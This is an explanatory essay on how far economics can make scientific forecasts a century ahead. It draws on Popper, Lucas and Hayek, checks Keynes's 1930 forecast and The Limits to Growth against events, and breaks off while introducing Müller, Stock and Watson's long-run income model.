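# Can economics say anything scientific about the distant future?

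## What makes a claim about the distant future scientific

Long-range economic projection uses economic data and theory to make claims about incomes, prices, interest rates or technology many decades ahead. Governments and researchers do it routinely. The US Social Security Administration projects several economic variables 75 years out, and the economist William Nordhaus has used forecasts of output per person up to 2100 to study climate policy. Lunsford and West (2024) cite both examples in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* to show why it matters whether such forecasts work.

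The disagreement is sharpest over the distant future, a century or more from now. Critics, many of them economists, say economics has no data on this period because nobody has observed it. Defenders answer that economics also has theory, which remains valid over time. For example, people will presumably still buy less of something when its price rises. Both points are true, but they settle little until we know what kind of claim is being made and how much of it rests on the theory.

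### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

An unconditional forecast is a statement of what will happen, for example that average income in 2126 will be five times what it is today. A conditional forecast is a statement of what will happen if stated assumptions hold, for example that people will buy less petrol if the government doubles the tax on it and little else changes.

Economists have long defended their subject by saying that it makes conditional forecasts. In 1954 the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, published a volume on long-range projection. Ruggles (1954), in *Introduction to "Long-Range Economic Projection"*, warned readers not to treat its contents as prophecy. He wrote that unconditional forecasts "can never have a completely scientific basis", because some influences always lie outside the forecaster's model, and many influences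 on an economy belong to physics or the other social sciences. If people act freely and a few of them have great influence, that alone may make accurate forecasting impossible. He concluded that economics could become a highly developed science while its long-term projections stayed unreliable.

Samuelson (1965) took a similar line in *Economic Forecasting and Science*. He joked that students all over the country were writing doctoral theses so that forecasters could cut the error in next year's figure for national output from $10 billion to $9 billion. He observed that some of the best economists were fairly poor forecasters. He expected a good economist to have good judgment about what would happen "under certain specified conditions", which is a different skill from extending this year's trend into next year.

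This defence is a little too easy. Heilbroner, in *On the Limits of Economic Prediction*, granted that parts of economics involve no prediction, but thought most economists would agree that prediction is a central purpose of much of it, particularly when governments use it to make policy. A minister deciding how high to build a sea wall wants to know what will happen. A conditional forecast helps only if there are grounds for believing its conditions will hold, so the burden of proof shifts to those conditions.

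A conditional forecast can also be empty. "If income grows by 2 percent a year for a century, it will be about seven times higher" is arithmetic, and no discovery about the economy could refute it. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, linked the word "scientific" to forecasts that make a verifiable prediction. The encyclopedia article *Prediction and Forecasting, Economic* requires forecasts to be verifiable at least in principle. It rejects those that are too vague ever to turn out wrong and those that depend on wildly improbable assumptions, because neither kind is verifiable in substance.

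A forecast made in 2026 of average income in 2126 is verifiable in principle, because anyone alive in 2126 can compare it with the actual figure. But the comparison will come too late to check the forecaster, who will be dead, or any policy based on the forecast, which will have run its course. Armstrong's *Forecasting with Econometric Methods* quotes the economist Carl Christ, who wrote in 1951 that "the ultimate test" of a statistical model of the economy comes with checking its predictions. For the distant future, that test has to take an indirect form, such as trying the same method on the past or at a shorter horizon.

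### Identification and extrapolation

Much of the modern argument depends on two further terms, and an ice-cream seller can illustrate both. Suppose she finds that she sold the most on the days when she charged the most. Hot weather brought in more customers and also led her to raise the price, so her records don't show that high prices attract customers. To learn the effect of the price alone, she could toss a coin each morning and charge £2.00 on heads and £2.20 on tails. Hot days would then fall about equally into both groups, and the remaining difference in sales would be the effect of the price. Economists use the word identification for this kind of research design, which separates the effect of one cause from everything that varies with it.

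Suppose the coin tosses show that the extra 20p, a rise of 10 percent, reduces her sales by 5 percent. What would happen if she charged £6? Answering requires extrapolation, which means using a relation estimated on one range of data to make claims outside that range. Perhaps every extra 20p reduces her sales by another 5 percent of their original level, in which case she sells nothing at £6. Or perhaps every further rise of 10 percent reduces her remaining sales by 5 percent, in which case she keeps more than half of her original sales. Both rules fit the coin-toss results perfectly, so the experiment, though flawless, can't show which one is right.

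Simon Kuznets described the same problem for whole economies in his paper in the NBER volume, *Concepts and Assumptions in Long-Term Projections of National Product* (1954). He named three standard curves that one could fit to American output from 1870 to 1940 and then extend to 1980. The data were too sparse to show which curve was right, and the projections would differ significantly depending on the choice. He thought a well-founded theory of economic growth would settle the matter, but said he knew of none.

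Kuznets also explained why experiments let natural scientists predict with confidence. A chemist can heat the same substance in the same vessel tomorrow and get the same result, because the conditions are the same. Nobody can restore the conditions of the past century in the next one. The best substitute Kuznets could offer was to judge whether future changes will fall within the range of those a trend has already lasted through. There is some reason to expect a trend that persisted through wars, slumps and changes of government to persist through more of them, while a trend from a quiet period has hardly been tested. Since much about future changes is unknown, he called the step from past to future "an act of faith", though one that can have better or worse grounds.

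Identifying a causal effect makes a claim more secure within the range a study covers, but it does not shorten the extrapolation from that range to the distant future. A forecaster has reason to want both the long coverage of a loose historical correlation over two centuries and the causal evidence of a clean experiment over two summers.

### How little a century of data holds

A hundred years of yearly figures is a large sample for questions about next year, because it contains about a hundred year-to-year changes. But it contains only four separate 25-year changes, two 50-year changes, and one 100-year change, so it is a small sample for questions about the distant future. Using overlapping periods adds almost no information, because the century starting in 1921 shares 99 of its years with the century starting in 1920.

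Statisticians have measured this shortage of long-run data. Müller and Watson (2020), in *Low-Frequency Analysis of Economic Time Series*, treat a movement as long-run if it lasts for a non-negligible fraction of the record, so even decade-to-decade changes qualify in 70 years of data. In *Low-Frequency Econometrics*, Müller and Watson (2015) studied American growth in output per person from 1947 to 2014. They compressed 272 quarterly observations into 12 averages that capture movements longer than about 11 years, so the effective sample size for long-run purposes was 12. They estimated average growth at 1.94 percent a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 1.43 to 2.45.

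An interval one percentage point wide for annual growth is precise over a few years but not over a century, because growth compounds. An economy that grows by 1 percent a year for 100 years ends up 2.7 times as rich, and one that grows by 2 percent ends up 7.2 times as rich. At the lower end of Müller and Watson's interval, income rises to about 4 times its starting level in a century, and at the upper end to about 11 times. This range assumes that growth fluctuates around one fixed average, and it is wider if the average drifts.

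Lunsford and West tested how far ahead simple methods can forecast with accurate ranges of uncertainty. They used 136 yearly series, most running from the 1870s to 2020, which covered ten variables such as income growth, inflation and interest rates in up to 18 rich countries. They gave six statistical models the first 48 years of each series, forecast the average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years, then moved forward one year and repeated the process. Each forecast came with a range that should have contained the outcome 68 percent of the time.

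Some of the models did reasonably well at 10 and 25 years. In one of the better ones, each year's value depends partly on the previous year's. For variables that tend to return to an average, such as income growth, half of that model's success rates fell between 61 and 80 percent at 10 years and between 53 and 78 percent at 25. At 50 years, no model was well calibrated for any group of variables.

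The data do not clearly show whether that last result arose because the models are wrong about half-centuries or because there are too few half-centuries to judge by. For income growth, the exercise produced 53 forecasts per country at the 50-year horizon, the first for 1919 to 1968 and the last for 1971 to 2020, but that span contains only two 50-year periods that don't overlap. Adding countries helps less than it seems to, because they went through the same wars and the same Depression. Either way, a forecaster who offers a range for 2126 is working at twice the horizon at which these methods stopped giving reliable ranges.

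### Popper and the growth of knowledge

The obstacles discussed so far are practical, and a longer record would ease them. Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, argued that another obstacle would remain however much data we had. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he criticized the belief that history develops according to laws towards a fixed end, a belief he attributed to Marx among others.

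Part of Popper's case is that scientific predictions typically have the form "if X takes place, then Y will take place", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains. Astronomers can forecast eclipses unconditionally only because the solar system is "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent", so they know the relevant conditions centuries ahead. Human society has none of these properties, and most sciences don't make such forecasts either, so astronomy is a poor model for a science of history.

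Popper added that a law holds everywhere, whereas a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produced it and may reverse when they change. In a passage that the decision-making website Farnam Street reproduces, he remarked that the most careful observation of one developing caterpillar will not help anyone foresee the butterfly. Economists likewise have only one world economy to observe.

Popper's central argument has two premises. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history. The argument depends mainly on the second premise, which Popper supported by arguing that if we could anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow, we would know it today. The economist John Kay repeats Popper's example that to predict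 the creation of the wheel is to invent it. Popper admitted that this reasoning was not a proof, and referred to a separate proof, which he later published, that no predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

If the argument is sound, it is a serious problem for long-range economics, because economists attribute most of the growth in income per person over the past two centuries to new techniques. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* contends that the second premise is true only by definition. Popper uses "future knowledge" to mean what people will know later and do not know now, so nobody can know any of it now. It does not follow that nobody can successfully predict what people will come to know. The essay also mentions a softer objection, that people at the start of the twentieth century foresaw television without knowing how to build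 one. Its author still expects unanticipated discoveries to shape the future, as they have shaped the past, and denies only that logic proves they will.

In a 1957 preface, quoted by the blogger naimisha_forest in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper called his refutation of historical prediction perfectly compatible with testing social theories, including economic ones, by predicting that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. The refutation ruled out predicting history only to the extent that new knowledge influences it.

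An economist who projects incomes can give a better reply, that the forecast names no inventions. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones, and perhaps an economist can estimate how much new techniques will contribute each year without knowing what they are. Ruggles had a similar idea when he suggested that a few variables might be enough for a projection if the many others were individually minor or tended to balance out.

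The reply depends on inventions being like house fires, which are numerous and mostly independent of one another, so their total is steady. The rate of progress may be steady for the same reason if progress consists of a great many small improvements. But if a handful of inventions account for most of it, the average rate over the past century depends heavily on which of them happened to occur then. Even a steady rate would be a trend in Popper's sense, and the conditions behind it might not last.

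### Lucas and relations that move

The economist Robert Lucas raised a similar worry in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). He criticized the practice of estimating statistical relations from past data and then using them to simulate the long-run effects of untried policies. Lucas argued that these relations describe people's decisions, which depend partly on what people expect. A new policy changes those expectations, so the relations will change too.

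His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the apparent trade-off in which higher inflation goes with higher output and lower unemployment. Lucas imagined sellers spread over many separate markets. Each seller sees the price of her own good rise and cannot tell whether demand for that good has increased, which is a reason to produce more, or whether all prices are rising together, which is not. She guesses from experience and attributes part of the rise to her own market. A general rise in prices that nobody expected therefore raises output a little everywhere. In simplified form:

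output = normal output + b × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose b is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2 percent for years, so sellers expect 2 percent. In a year with 4 percent inflation, output is 1 percent above normal. A statistician with decades of such data will find a stable relation between inflation and output, and may advise the government to keep inflation at 4 percent permanently. But once sellers expect 4 percent, actual inflation matches expected inflation and output returns to normal. The relation in the data was real, but it was the wrong basis for predicting the policy's effect. In Lucas's model, b also shrinks as general prices become more volatile, because sellers learn to interpret a higher price as inflation.

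Lucas's second point matters more for long horizons. Commercial forecasters at the time did well from quarter to quarter by constantly re-estimating their equations and adjusting them for recent errors. Lucas took this as a sign that the parameters in those equations were drifting. If they drift at random, a model can have small errors for the next quarter while the uncertainty about its long-run behaviour is infinite, so a good short-term record is no evidence about the long run.

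Lucas was writing about changes in government policy. Over a century, people's lifespans, family sizes, property and work also change, and any of these changes could alter a relation estimated from decisions made under today's conditions.

Lucas himself began the reply to his critique. He thought it mattered only occasionally for short-term forecasting, and he called conditional forecasting "entirely operational", if demanding, where a policy takes the form of a rule that people understand. The remedy is to start from things that stay the same while the observed relations shift, such as people's preferences and the technical facts of production, and to work out from these how people would behave under new conditions. Much of the discipline adopted this approach, and it gives economists grounds to claim a theory that stays valid over time.

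Lucas's approach only partly works for the distant future. He expected one component of b to be reasonably stable over time and between economies "at a similar level of development". That component reflects how easily goods can be stored and how willing people are to work more now and less later. But an economy seven times as rich as today's would not be at a similar level of development. In a footnote he added that shifts in technology probably do follow a random walk, a path on which each step is independent of the last. The uncertainty about a random walk grows with the square root of time, so it is ten times as large a hundred years ahead as it is one year ahead.

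### Patterns without particulars

Friedrich Hayek's Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), argued that economists should aim for less than specific predictions, because economies are too complex for anyone to collect the facts such predictions would need. Market prices reflect what millions of people separately know, and no observer can gather all of that knowledge. Hayek cited with approval sixteenth-century Spanish scholars who held that only God could know the exact mathematical price of a thing. Averages don't solve the problem, because economic outcomes depend on how the individual elements connect with one another as well as on how common each kind is. This counts against the comparison between inventions and house fires, since inventions build on each other.

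Hayek argued that theory can supply "pattern predictions", statements about the general character of what will happen. He gave the example of a ball game between players of about equal skill. Predicting the result would require knowing the state of each player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at every moment, but a spectator who knows the rules can still say which game it is and what sorts of moves to expect. He insisted that such predictions "can be falsified" and therefore have empirical content. His own theory of unemployment, for example, would be in doubt if a general rise in wages, with the quantity of money constant, did not put people out of work.

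Applied to forecasts a century ahead, this would allow an economist to say that if a mineral becomes scarce relative to demand, and markets set its price, the price will rise and people will use less of it and look for substitutes. The economist could not say what the price would be or when it would rise. Many defenders of long-range economics would accept that limit, though it means the minister still would not know how high to build the sea wall.

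The ball game also shows where pattern prediction might fail. The spectator can say what to expect because the rules stay the same throughout the game. A forecaster of the distant future has to assume that markets, wages and property will work in 2126 roughly as they do now, and the theory cannot establish that they will.

### Four questions

Readers cannot wait a century to check a claim about the distant future, so they have to judge it by how its author arrived at it. Four questions help them do this.

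When a claim about the distant future rests on historical data, the length of the record matters less than the number of separate long-run changes it contains and the range of conditions it covers.

Judging a claim about the distant future requires knowing what its author assumed, including the choice of curve, how technology behaves, and what stays fixed while everything else changes. For a conditional forecast, it also requires knowing the condition and whether there is any reason to believe it will hold.

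A claim about the distant future is scientific only if something could have shown it wrong, such as a forecast whose date has passed, a stretch of history the author did not use, or a competing method applied to the same facts. Without such a test, the claim may still be useful as an exercise in reasoning, but it is not scientific.

It also matters who has objected to a claim. Events will come too late to correct the author, so most corrections have to come from people who know the methods well enough to say which assumption they would not make.

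## Two forecasts that can now be checked: Keynes in 1930 and The Limits to Growth in 1972

Most forecasts of the distant future still have decades to run, but two famous ones are old enough to compare with events. The British economist John Maynard Keynes published the earlier one, *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), at the start of the Great Depression. The date he chose for his forecast is now about four years away.

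### Keynes's forecast for 2030

Keynes predicted in 1930 that the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high a hundred years later. He also expected so little work to be needed that people would share out what remained, perhaps in "three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week", largely because most of them would be unhappy doing nothing.

Keynes calculated that if the world's capital, meaning its machines, buildings and transport, grew by 2 percent a year, there would be about seven and a half times as much of it after a century. He thought technical efficiency was growing by more than 1 percent a year even in Europe, which was lagging, and he noted that American factory output per head rose 40 percent between 1919 and 1925. He never combined these figures into a calculation of income. His forecast that living standards would rise four- to eightfold in a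 century implies growth of 1.4 to 2.1 percent a year.

The longer historical record gave little support for Keynes's forecast of continued growth. He wrote that living standards in the civilised parts of the world hardly changed in the four thousand years before 1700, when the best periods were at most twice as good as others. A forecaster who fitted a trend to that whole history would have predicted almost no growth. Keynes relied on the last two or three centuries because he thought people had learned in that time to accumulate capital and to invent things continually. His forecast depended mainly on that judgment, which no statistics available in 1930 could have confirmed.

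Keynes also claimed that the struggle for subsistence might be over, or nearly over, within a century, "assuming no important wars and no important increase in population". Neither condition held, since the Second World War began nine years later and the world's population has roughly quadrupled. But he attached no such conditions to his prediction about living standards, so we can check it against what happened.

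Keynes's 1930 forecast that the standard of life in progressive countries would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years has mostly held up so far. Output per person in the United States is now about seven times its 1929 level. In Britain it is between four and five times its 1930 level, near the bottom of his range. Output per person is an imperfect measure of the standard of life because it doesn't account for the distribution of income, but no reasonable correction would make the forecast badly wrong.

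Keynes left himself some room by never listing the progressive countries his forecast covered. Britain and the United States stayed rich, but income per person in Argentina, which was about as rich as Germany in 1930, has risen only about threefold. The forecast is also a single success, which is little evidence of how often such forecasts succeed.

### Why the hours did not fall

Keynes did much worse on working time. Full-time employees now work a little over 40 hours a week in the United States and about 37 in Britain. If we include part-time workers, the averages are roughly 34 and 32, still more than double what he expected.

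Keynes was right that hours had been falling. The American full-time week shrank from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930. Another fall of 22 hours would have brought it to 25 by 2030, and another fall of the same percentage to 32. A fifteen-hour week therefore required the decline to speed up.

Keynes was also right about how much people could produce in a short week. At today's output per hour, Americans could produce the average income of 1929 by working about five hours a week, and about three times that income by working fifteen. He foresaw that farming, mining and manufacturing would need only a quarter of the effort people then put into them. Those industries employed more than four in ten American workers in 1930 and employ about one in ten now, though imports account for part of the change. Most of the workers no longer needed there moved into other jobs, such as nursing, teaching and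 selling, instead of taking more leisure.

Economists have offered several explanations for why working hours fell less than Keynes forecast. Keynes suggested one himself. He divided human needs into absolute needs, which we feel whatever other people have, and relative needs, which we satisfy by having more than our neighbours. He admitted that relative needs might be insatiable but assumed that absolute needs would matter most. Absolute needs have also turned out to be less fixed than he thought, because people now need things that did not exist in 1930, such as heart bypasses and mobile phones. Another explanation is that higher wages let people afford more time off but also raise the income they give up with each hour of it.

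Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* argues that hours stopped falling in the 1980s because the well-off took most of the gains in productivity from then on. This fits the timing better than an explanation based on insatiable human wants, which were presumably no more insatiable in 1985 than in 1955. But it can't be the full explanation, because the people who took the gains could easily have afforded a fifteen-hour week, and most of them did not choose one. Some people have also taken their leisure as longer schooling, longer holidays and more years of retirement, so weekly hours understate how much Keynes got right.

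Keynes needed different kinds of evidence to forecast income and working hours. For income, he had to assume that capital and technique would keep growing as they had recently, but for hours he had to predict how ordinary people would behave at incomes they had never had. His only evidence for this was the idle rich, who he thought had "failed disastrously" at using their freedom. He set that evidence aside, saying he felt sure that everyone else would do better with practice.

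### How World3 produces a collapse

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) used a computer model to look more than a century ahead and reached a much gloomier conclusion than Keynes. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and their colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published the book for the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with global problems. Their model of the whole world, World3, runs from 1900 to 2100.

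World3 tracks five main quantities: population, industrial capital, food, nonrenewable resources and pollution. About a hundred causal links connect them, and many of these links form feedback loops. In a positive loop, an increase leads to a further increase. More people have more babies, who grow up to have babies of their own, and more factories produce more goods, some of which are used to build new factories. In a negative loop, an increase has effects that counteract it. A larger population has less food per person, so more people die.

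The positive loops dominate at first, and the model's economy grows exponentially. In the "standard run", which assumes that people keep behaving much as they did between 1900 and 1970, resource depletion ends this growth. As the best ores run out, mining needs more equipment to produce the same amount of metal. If an economy builds eight new machines a year and loses five to wear, it gains three. Once mining takes four of the eight, only four are left to replace the five that wear out elsewhere, and industry begins to shrink. Farming depends on industry for fertiliser and fuel, so food production falls too. Population keeps rising for a while, because family size takes time to fall, and then declines as more people die from hunger and poor health care.

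Delays explain why the model overshoots its limits instead of levelling off below them, because harm keeps growing for a time even after society sees it and starts to act. The MIT team illustrated this with a separate study of the pesticide DDT. If the world had begun cutting DDT use in 1970 and stopped entirely by 2000, the amount in fish would have kept rising for more than ten years and returned to its 1970 level only in 1995.

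The standard run assumes that in 1970 the world had enough resources to last 250 years at that year's rate of use. But if use grows by 4 percent a year, a 250-year supply lasts about 60 years, and a 500-year supply lasts less than 80. When *The Limits to Growth* doubled the resources in the model, the industrial boom lasted a little longer, but a collapse still followed, this time because of rising pollution.

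The team avoided a collapse by imposing limits from outside the model. In one run they held population constant from 1975 and industrial capital from 1990, cut resource use and pollution per unit of output to a quarter of their 1970 levels, and shifted spending towards food and services. Average income settled at about three times the world average of the time. When they delayed similar policies until 2000, resources were severely depleted.

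### What the authors claimed

The MIT team wrote that their graphs were "not exact predictions" and deliberately left off the vertical scales. They compared the model to a ball thrown into the air. We can predict that the ball will rise, slow down and fall, but not exactly where it will land unless we know the wind and the force of the throw. This aim is much like Hayek's pattern prediction, and it is reasonable. The team also rejected simple trend lines. They calculated that if each large country kept its 1960s growth rate, income per person in 2000 would be $23,200 in Japan and $100 in China, and remarked that most people would rightly find such results ridiculous.

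*The Limits to Growth* was less modest elsewhere, stating that without a major change in the present system, the growth of both population and industry "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". It added that it had used the most optimistic estimate in every doubtful case.

That statement is a conditional forecast, and its condition is ambiguous. People have always responded to shortages by finding new deposits, using less and inventing substitutes. If these responses belong to the present system, a model without them misdescribes it. If they count as a major change, growth could continue for centuries without refuting the forecast. The economists' attack was largely about which reading made sense.

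### Measurement without data

The attack began with an earlier model, World2, which the MIT engineer Jay Forrester had published in his book *World Dynamics* (1971). Forrester had founded system dynamics, the method of modelling feedback loops that the *Limits* team also used. World2 linked 43 variables through mostly nonlinear relations. In "World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data", Nordhaus (1973) complained that none of these relations came from data or empirical studies.

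Nordhaus gave a plainer version of his criticism the next year in an interview with the Dutch journalist Willem Oltmans, published in *On Growth* (Oltmans, 1974). One of his three main objections was that Forrester assumed population grows faster as people become richer, whereas almost every study had found the opposite. When Nordhaus stopped population growth in a simplified version of the model, the results changed completely, and people became richer than ever before. He also objected that the model had no technical progress, so the same inputs always gave the same output. Studies of the previous century had found output per unit of input rising by 1.5 to 3 percent a year.

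Nordhaus's third objection was that people in the model never adapt. In reality, when a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, so users economise and recycle, firms look for more of it, and manufacturers switch to something cheaper. Nordhaus said Forrester's people behaved like "dumb lemmings". But he limited this objection to things that somebody can own and sell, such as coal and ore. Nobody owns the air, so no price rises when it gets dirty, and he did not expect markets to solve pollution. His criticism is therefore much stronger against the run that collapses from resource depletion than against the one that collapses from pollution.

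Some social scientists in the 1970s went further and called such forecasting a-scientific. They argued that the models consisted of little more than rigid links between a few physical quantities and world output, that past experience often did not support these links, and that the models could not account for political or economic adaptation. Allen (1975), in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, concluded more mildly that Forrester and Meadows had overstated how suitable their model was for making policy.

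The *Limits* team was fairly open about the gaps. They wrote that they had only meagre data on how pollution affects lifespan, so they drew several possible curves and checked whether the choice changed the model's general behaviour. It didn't, and they kept the curve they found most plausible, in which ten times as much pollution does almost nothing and a hundred times as much does great harm. They argued that the structure of the feedback loops mattered much more than the numbers. But *Modelling Complexity for Policy* (2013) cites a 1976 examination which found the model so sensitive to some parameters that the team had to tune them to get the published results.

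Nordhaus also objected to the forecast's length, asking whether anyone's predictions about the next 130 years should be taken seriously when "long-run economic forecasts have generally fared quite poorly" (quoted in MacroBusiness' *Dr Keen*, 2020). Both *Dr Keen* and Resilience's *Why Economists Can’t Understand Complex Systems* (2018) apply this objection to Nordhaus himself, because he later built a climate model with a similar horizon that drew similar complaints.

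### How much progress is enough

When three of the original authors published an updated version in 1992, Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, reduced the dispute to a short calculation. Suppose that labour earns 60 percent of income, capital 20 percent, land 10 percent and natural resources 10 percent. Land is fixed, population grows by 1 percent a year, the use of natural resources falls by 0.5 percent a year as they run down, and capital grows in line with output. Income per person then rises only if technical progress is faster than

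(land share + resource share) × population growth + resource share × depletion rate
= 0.2 × 1% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 0.25% a year

The first part is there because each additional person leaves less land and fewer resources for everyone else, and the second because the resources are shrinking. Technical progress in rich countries had historically run at 1 to 2 percent a year, far above the threshold. In this example, income per person falls by about a quarter in a century with no progress, and rises about two and a half times with progress of 1 percent a year.

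The calculation also shows why the team's experiments with better technology did not impress Nordhaus. The experiments doubled the resources or cut pollution once, which only postpones the end if the drag continues every year. Progress would have to continue every year to offset it.

But the calculation depends on the assumed elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input to production can replace another. Nordhaus set it at one, which means that with enough capital, producers can get by with ever smaller amounts of a resource. If it is below one, every unit of output needs some minimum amount of the resource, and without technical progress, output eventually shrinks as fast as the resource does. Nordhaus conceded that even perfect markets could not prevent a decline in that case.

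He gave a similar example for pollution. If a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air were catastrophic, and nobody could reduce the emissions from each unit of output, the world economy could never grow more than about a quarter above its 1992 size. He thought nobody had shown these assumptions to be realistic, but he accepted that the dispute was "ultimately an empirical matter" and that critics would be wrong to claim the pessimistic scenario could not happen. This was a considerable retreat from 1974, when he had compared Forrester's model to an ant colony.

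### The reply from Forrester's group

Forrester, Low and Mass (1974) replied in *The debate on World dynamics*, concentrating on the claim about births, where Nordhaus had used real data. According to Resilience, which quotes the exchange, Nordhaus had plotted birth rates against income in several countries and drawn Forrester's assumption on the same graph, and the two disagreed badly. But in World2 the birth rate also depends on food, crowding and pollution. The curve Nordhaus drew for Forrester's assumption held these constant, although they varied in the real countries. When Forrester's group ran the whole model, its birth rates fell as income rose, roughly as in the data.

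As with the ice-cream seller, a raw comparison of rich and poor countries does not show what income alone does to births, so Nordhaus's graph did not refute the assumption. But Forrester's group had no evidence for it either. They had shown that the whole model could reproduce one pattern, which other models with different assumptions could also reproduce.

The objection about births hardly applies to World3, because *The Limits to Growth* plotted birth rates against income, found that they fell as countries grew richer, and built that relation into the model with a delay. Nordhaus's points about technical progress and prices apply to both models.

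Ugo Bardi, the physical chemist who wrote the Resilience article, defends Forrester by comparing him with Newton. Newton proposed a law of gravitation that seemed plausible, rather than fitting curves to data, then worked out how the planets would move and found that they moved that way. This is a good argument that a model need not start from statistics. But Newton could check his law against several planets that had gone round the sun many times, while Forrester had only one world and could not yet check whether it would collapse.

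Bardi also believes that the *Economic Journal*, which published Nordhaus's article, refused to print the reply, though he has no record that Forrester sent it there.

### Testing World3 against the record

Turner (2008) compared World3's runs with thirty years of data collected after *The Limits to Growth* appeared in 1972. The data fitted the standard run best and did not fit the runs with comprehensive technology or a stabilised population. This was a real test because the runs were fixed before the events happened, and World3 did quite well.

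Turner (2012), in *On the Cusp of Global Collapse*, again found that the standard run fitted best, and wrote that this run led to global collapse by about 2015. Turner (2014), in *Is Global Collapse Imminent*, kept that date for the start of a sharp fall in industrial output per person, and placed the fall in population after about 2030. The economist John Quiggin (2014), in *Is global collapse imminent*, was unconvinced, remarking that naming 2015 was a pretty big call when the year was less than four months away. Industrial output did not collapse as forecast.

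Other dates have also passed without the predicted peak. Nordhaus reported in 1973 that Forrester's model showed the world's material standard of living peaking in 1990, but output per person worldwide has risen by more than half since 1990. In the main scenario of the 1992 update of *The Limits to Growth*, food per person peaked in 1994 and fell by 40 percent over the next three decades, but it has actually risen. The MIT team always said that the timing of events in their runs was not meaningful, so a missed date cannot count against their general claim that growth ends in collapse until the century they allowed runs out in 2072.

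In *Update to limits to growth* (2021), Gaya Herrington repeated the comparison with newer data and four scenarios. She found that the data lay closest to the scenarios with doubled resources and with comprehensive technology. Growth stops within about a decade in both, but only the doubled-resources scenario ends in collapse. She also reported that the differences between the scenarios were rarely large and sometimes insignificant.

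Herrington's last finding limits what any of these matches can prove. All the scenarios start from the same past and grow along similar paths until shortly before their limits take effect, so data from the years of growth will fit a run that ends in collapse almost as well as one that doesn't. *Understanding Global Systems Today*, which fitted World3 to data from 1995 to 2012, left the overshoot untested for a similar reason. It could compare the growth parts of the model with public data, but had no accurate data on the physical limits.

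The most thorough recent attempt, *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023), adjusted the World3 model itself as well as comparing it with data. It changed 35 parameters one at a time, keeping whichever value brought the model closest to eight data series from the past fifty years, and repeated this until the fit stopped improving much. The overall error, measured as the model's typical miss as a share of the average level of the data, fell by 18 percent compared with the standard run. The new run still collapsed, between 2024 and 2030, because resources ran out.

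Some of the best-fitting values are odd. The delay before pollution causes damage rose from 20 years to 116. The share of working-age people in the labour force rose from 75 percent to 102 percent, which is impossible. A good fit is weak evidence that the model describes how the world works if the fitting procedure allows impossible values. The fit to food and human welfare also became worse than in the standard run.

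The resource stock is the most important case, because it determines when collapse occurs in the recalibrated model. When Nebel and colleagues repeated the procedure from a starting value twice as large, it settled on a different stock, with a slightly smaller overall error. So fifty years of data can't show how large the stock is. Nebel and colleagues also had to use fossil fuel consumption as a proxy for all nonrenewable resources, and carbon dioxide in the air as a proxy for all pollution.

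The recalibrated run also tests the model only for years after the data end, because Nebel and colleagues chose its parameters to match the earlier years. They acknowledged that the relations in the model hold only while the curves are rising, and that people would rearrange the economy in a collapse. They wrote in 2023 that industrial output in the model had just peaked, although the real index was still growing, more slowly than before. *A New Calculation of Global Trends*, a January 2026 guest post on Seneca Effect, observed that the run implied a large slump by 2025 and that world vehicle production had not followed the curve down. The period that Nebel and colleagues gave for the collapse ends in 2030, which is also the year Keynes's forecast was for.

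## Projecting incomes a century ahead from a century of data

Keynes gave a range without saying how likely it was, and *Limits* omitted the scales from its graphs. Neither forecast helps a government that has to put a price on carbon dioxide. A ton emitted today warms the planet for centuries, so the harm it does depends partly on how rich people will be long after 2100. Economists call the dollar value of that harm the social cost of carbon. The US government used it for more than a decade when setting rules for car fuel economy and power plants, and its interim figure in 2021 was $51 a ton.

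*The Social Cost of Carbon* (Rennert, Prest and colleagues, 2021) describes how economists estimate that cost. They run a model of the economy and the climate twice, once as a baseline and once with a small extra pulse of emissions, and add up the difference in damage over the next two or three hundred years. The result depends on future incomes. A richer world probably emits more and has more to lose from warming, though it can also afford more protection. Incomes also affect the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which economists mark down a future benefit to compare it with a present one, because a dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one.

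Yet nearly all the published projections stopped at 2100. To go beyond that date, the US government had taken five scenarios, treated them as equally likely although their makers had assigned them no probabilities, and assumed that growth in population and output would fall in a straight line to zero in 2300. An expert committee pointed out in the National Academies' *Valuing Climate Damages* (2017) that the government had given no reason for either choice, and recommended combining statistical forecasts with expert judgment.

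### A century of growth in 17 numbers

*An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2019) supplied the statistical forecasts. Müller and Watson had already reduced 272 quarters of American growth to 12 averages. With James Stock of Harvard, they did something similar for 113 countries, which together produce 96 percent of the world's output.

The data are yearly figures from 1900 to 2017 for GDP per person, the output of an economy divided by its population. For any year before 1950, they cover only 36 to 52 countries, fewer than half of the sample. Nearly all the others enter in 1950, so most countries have only 68 years of data.

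Müller and colleagues first remove the short-term swings from each country's income record, since a recession in 1958 has little bearing on incomes in 2118. They fit a straight line and a set of smooth waves that each take longer than about 15 years to repeat, and drop whatever is left over. This reduces a country with all 118 years of data to 17 numbers, one for its level of income, one for its trend and 15 for the waves. A country whose data start in 1950 is reduced to ten.

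They then split each country's income into two parts:

income per person = common factor × the country's relative position

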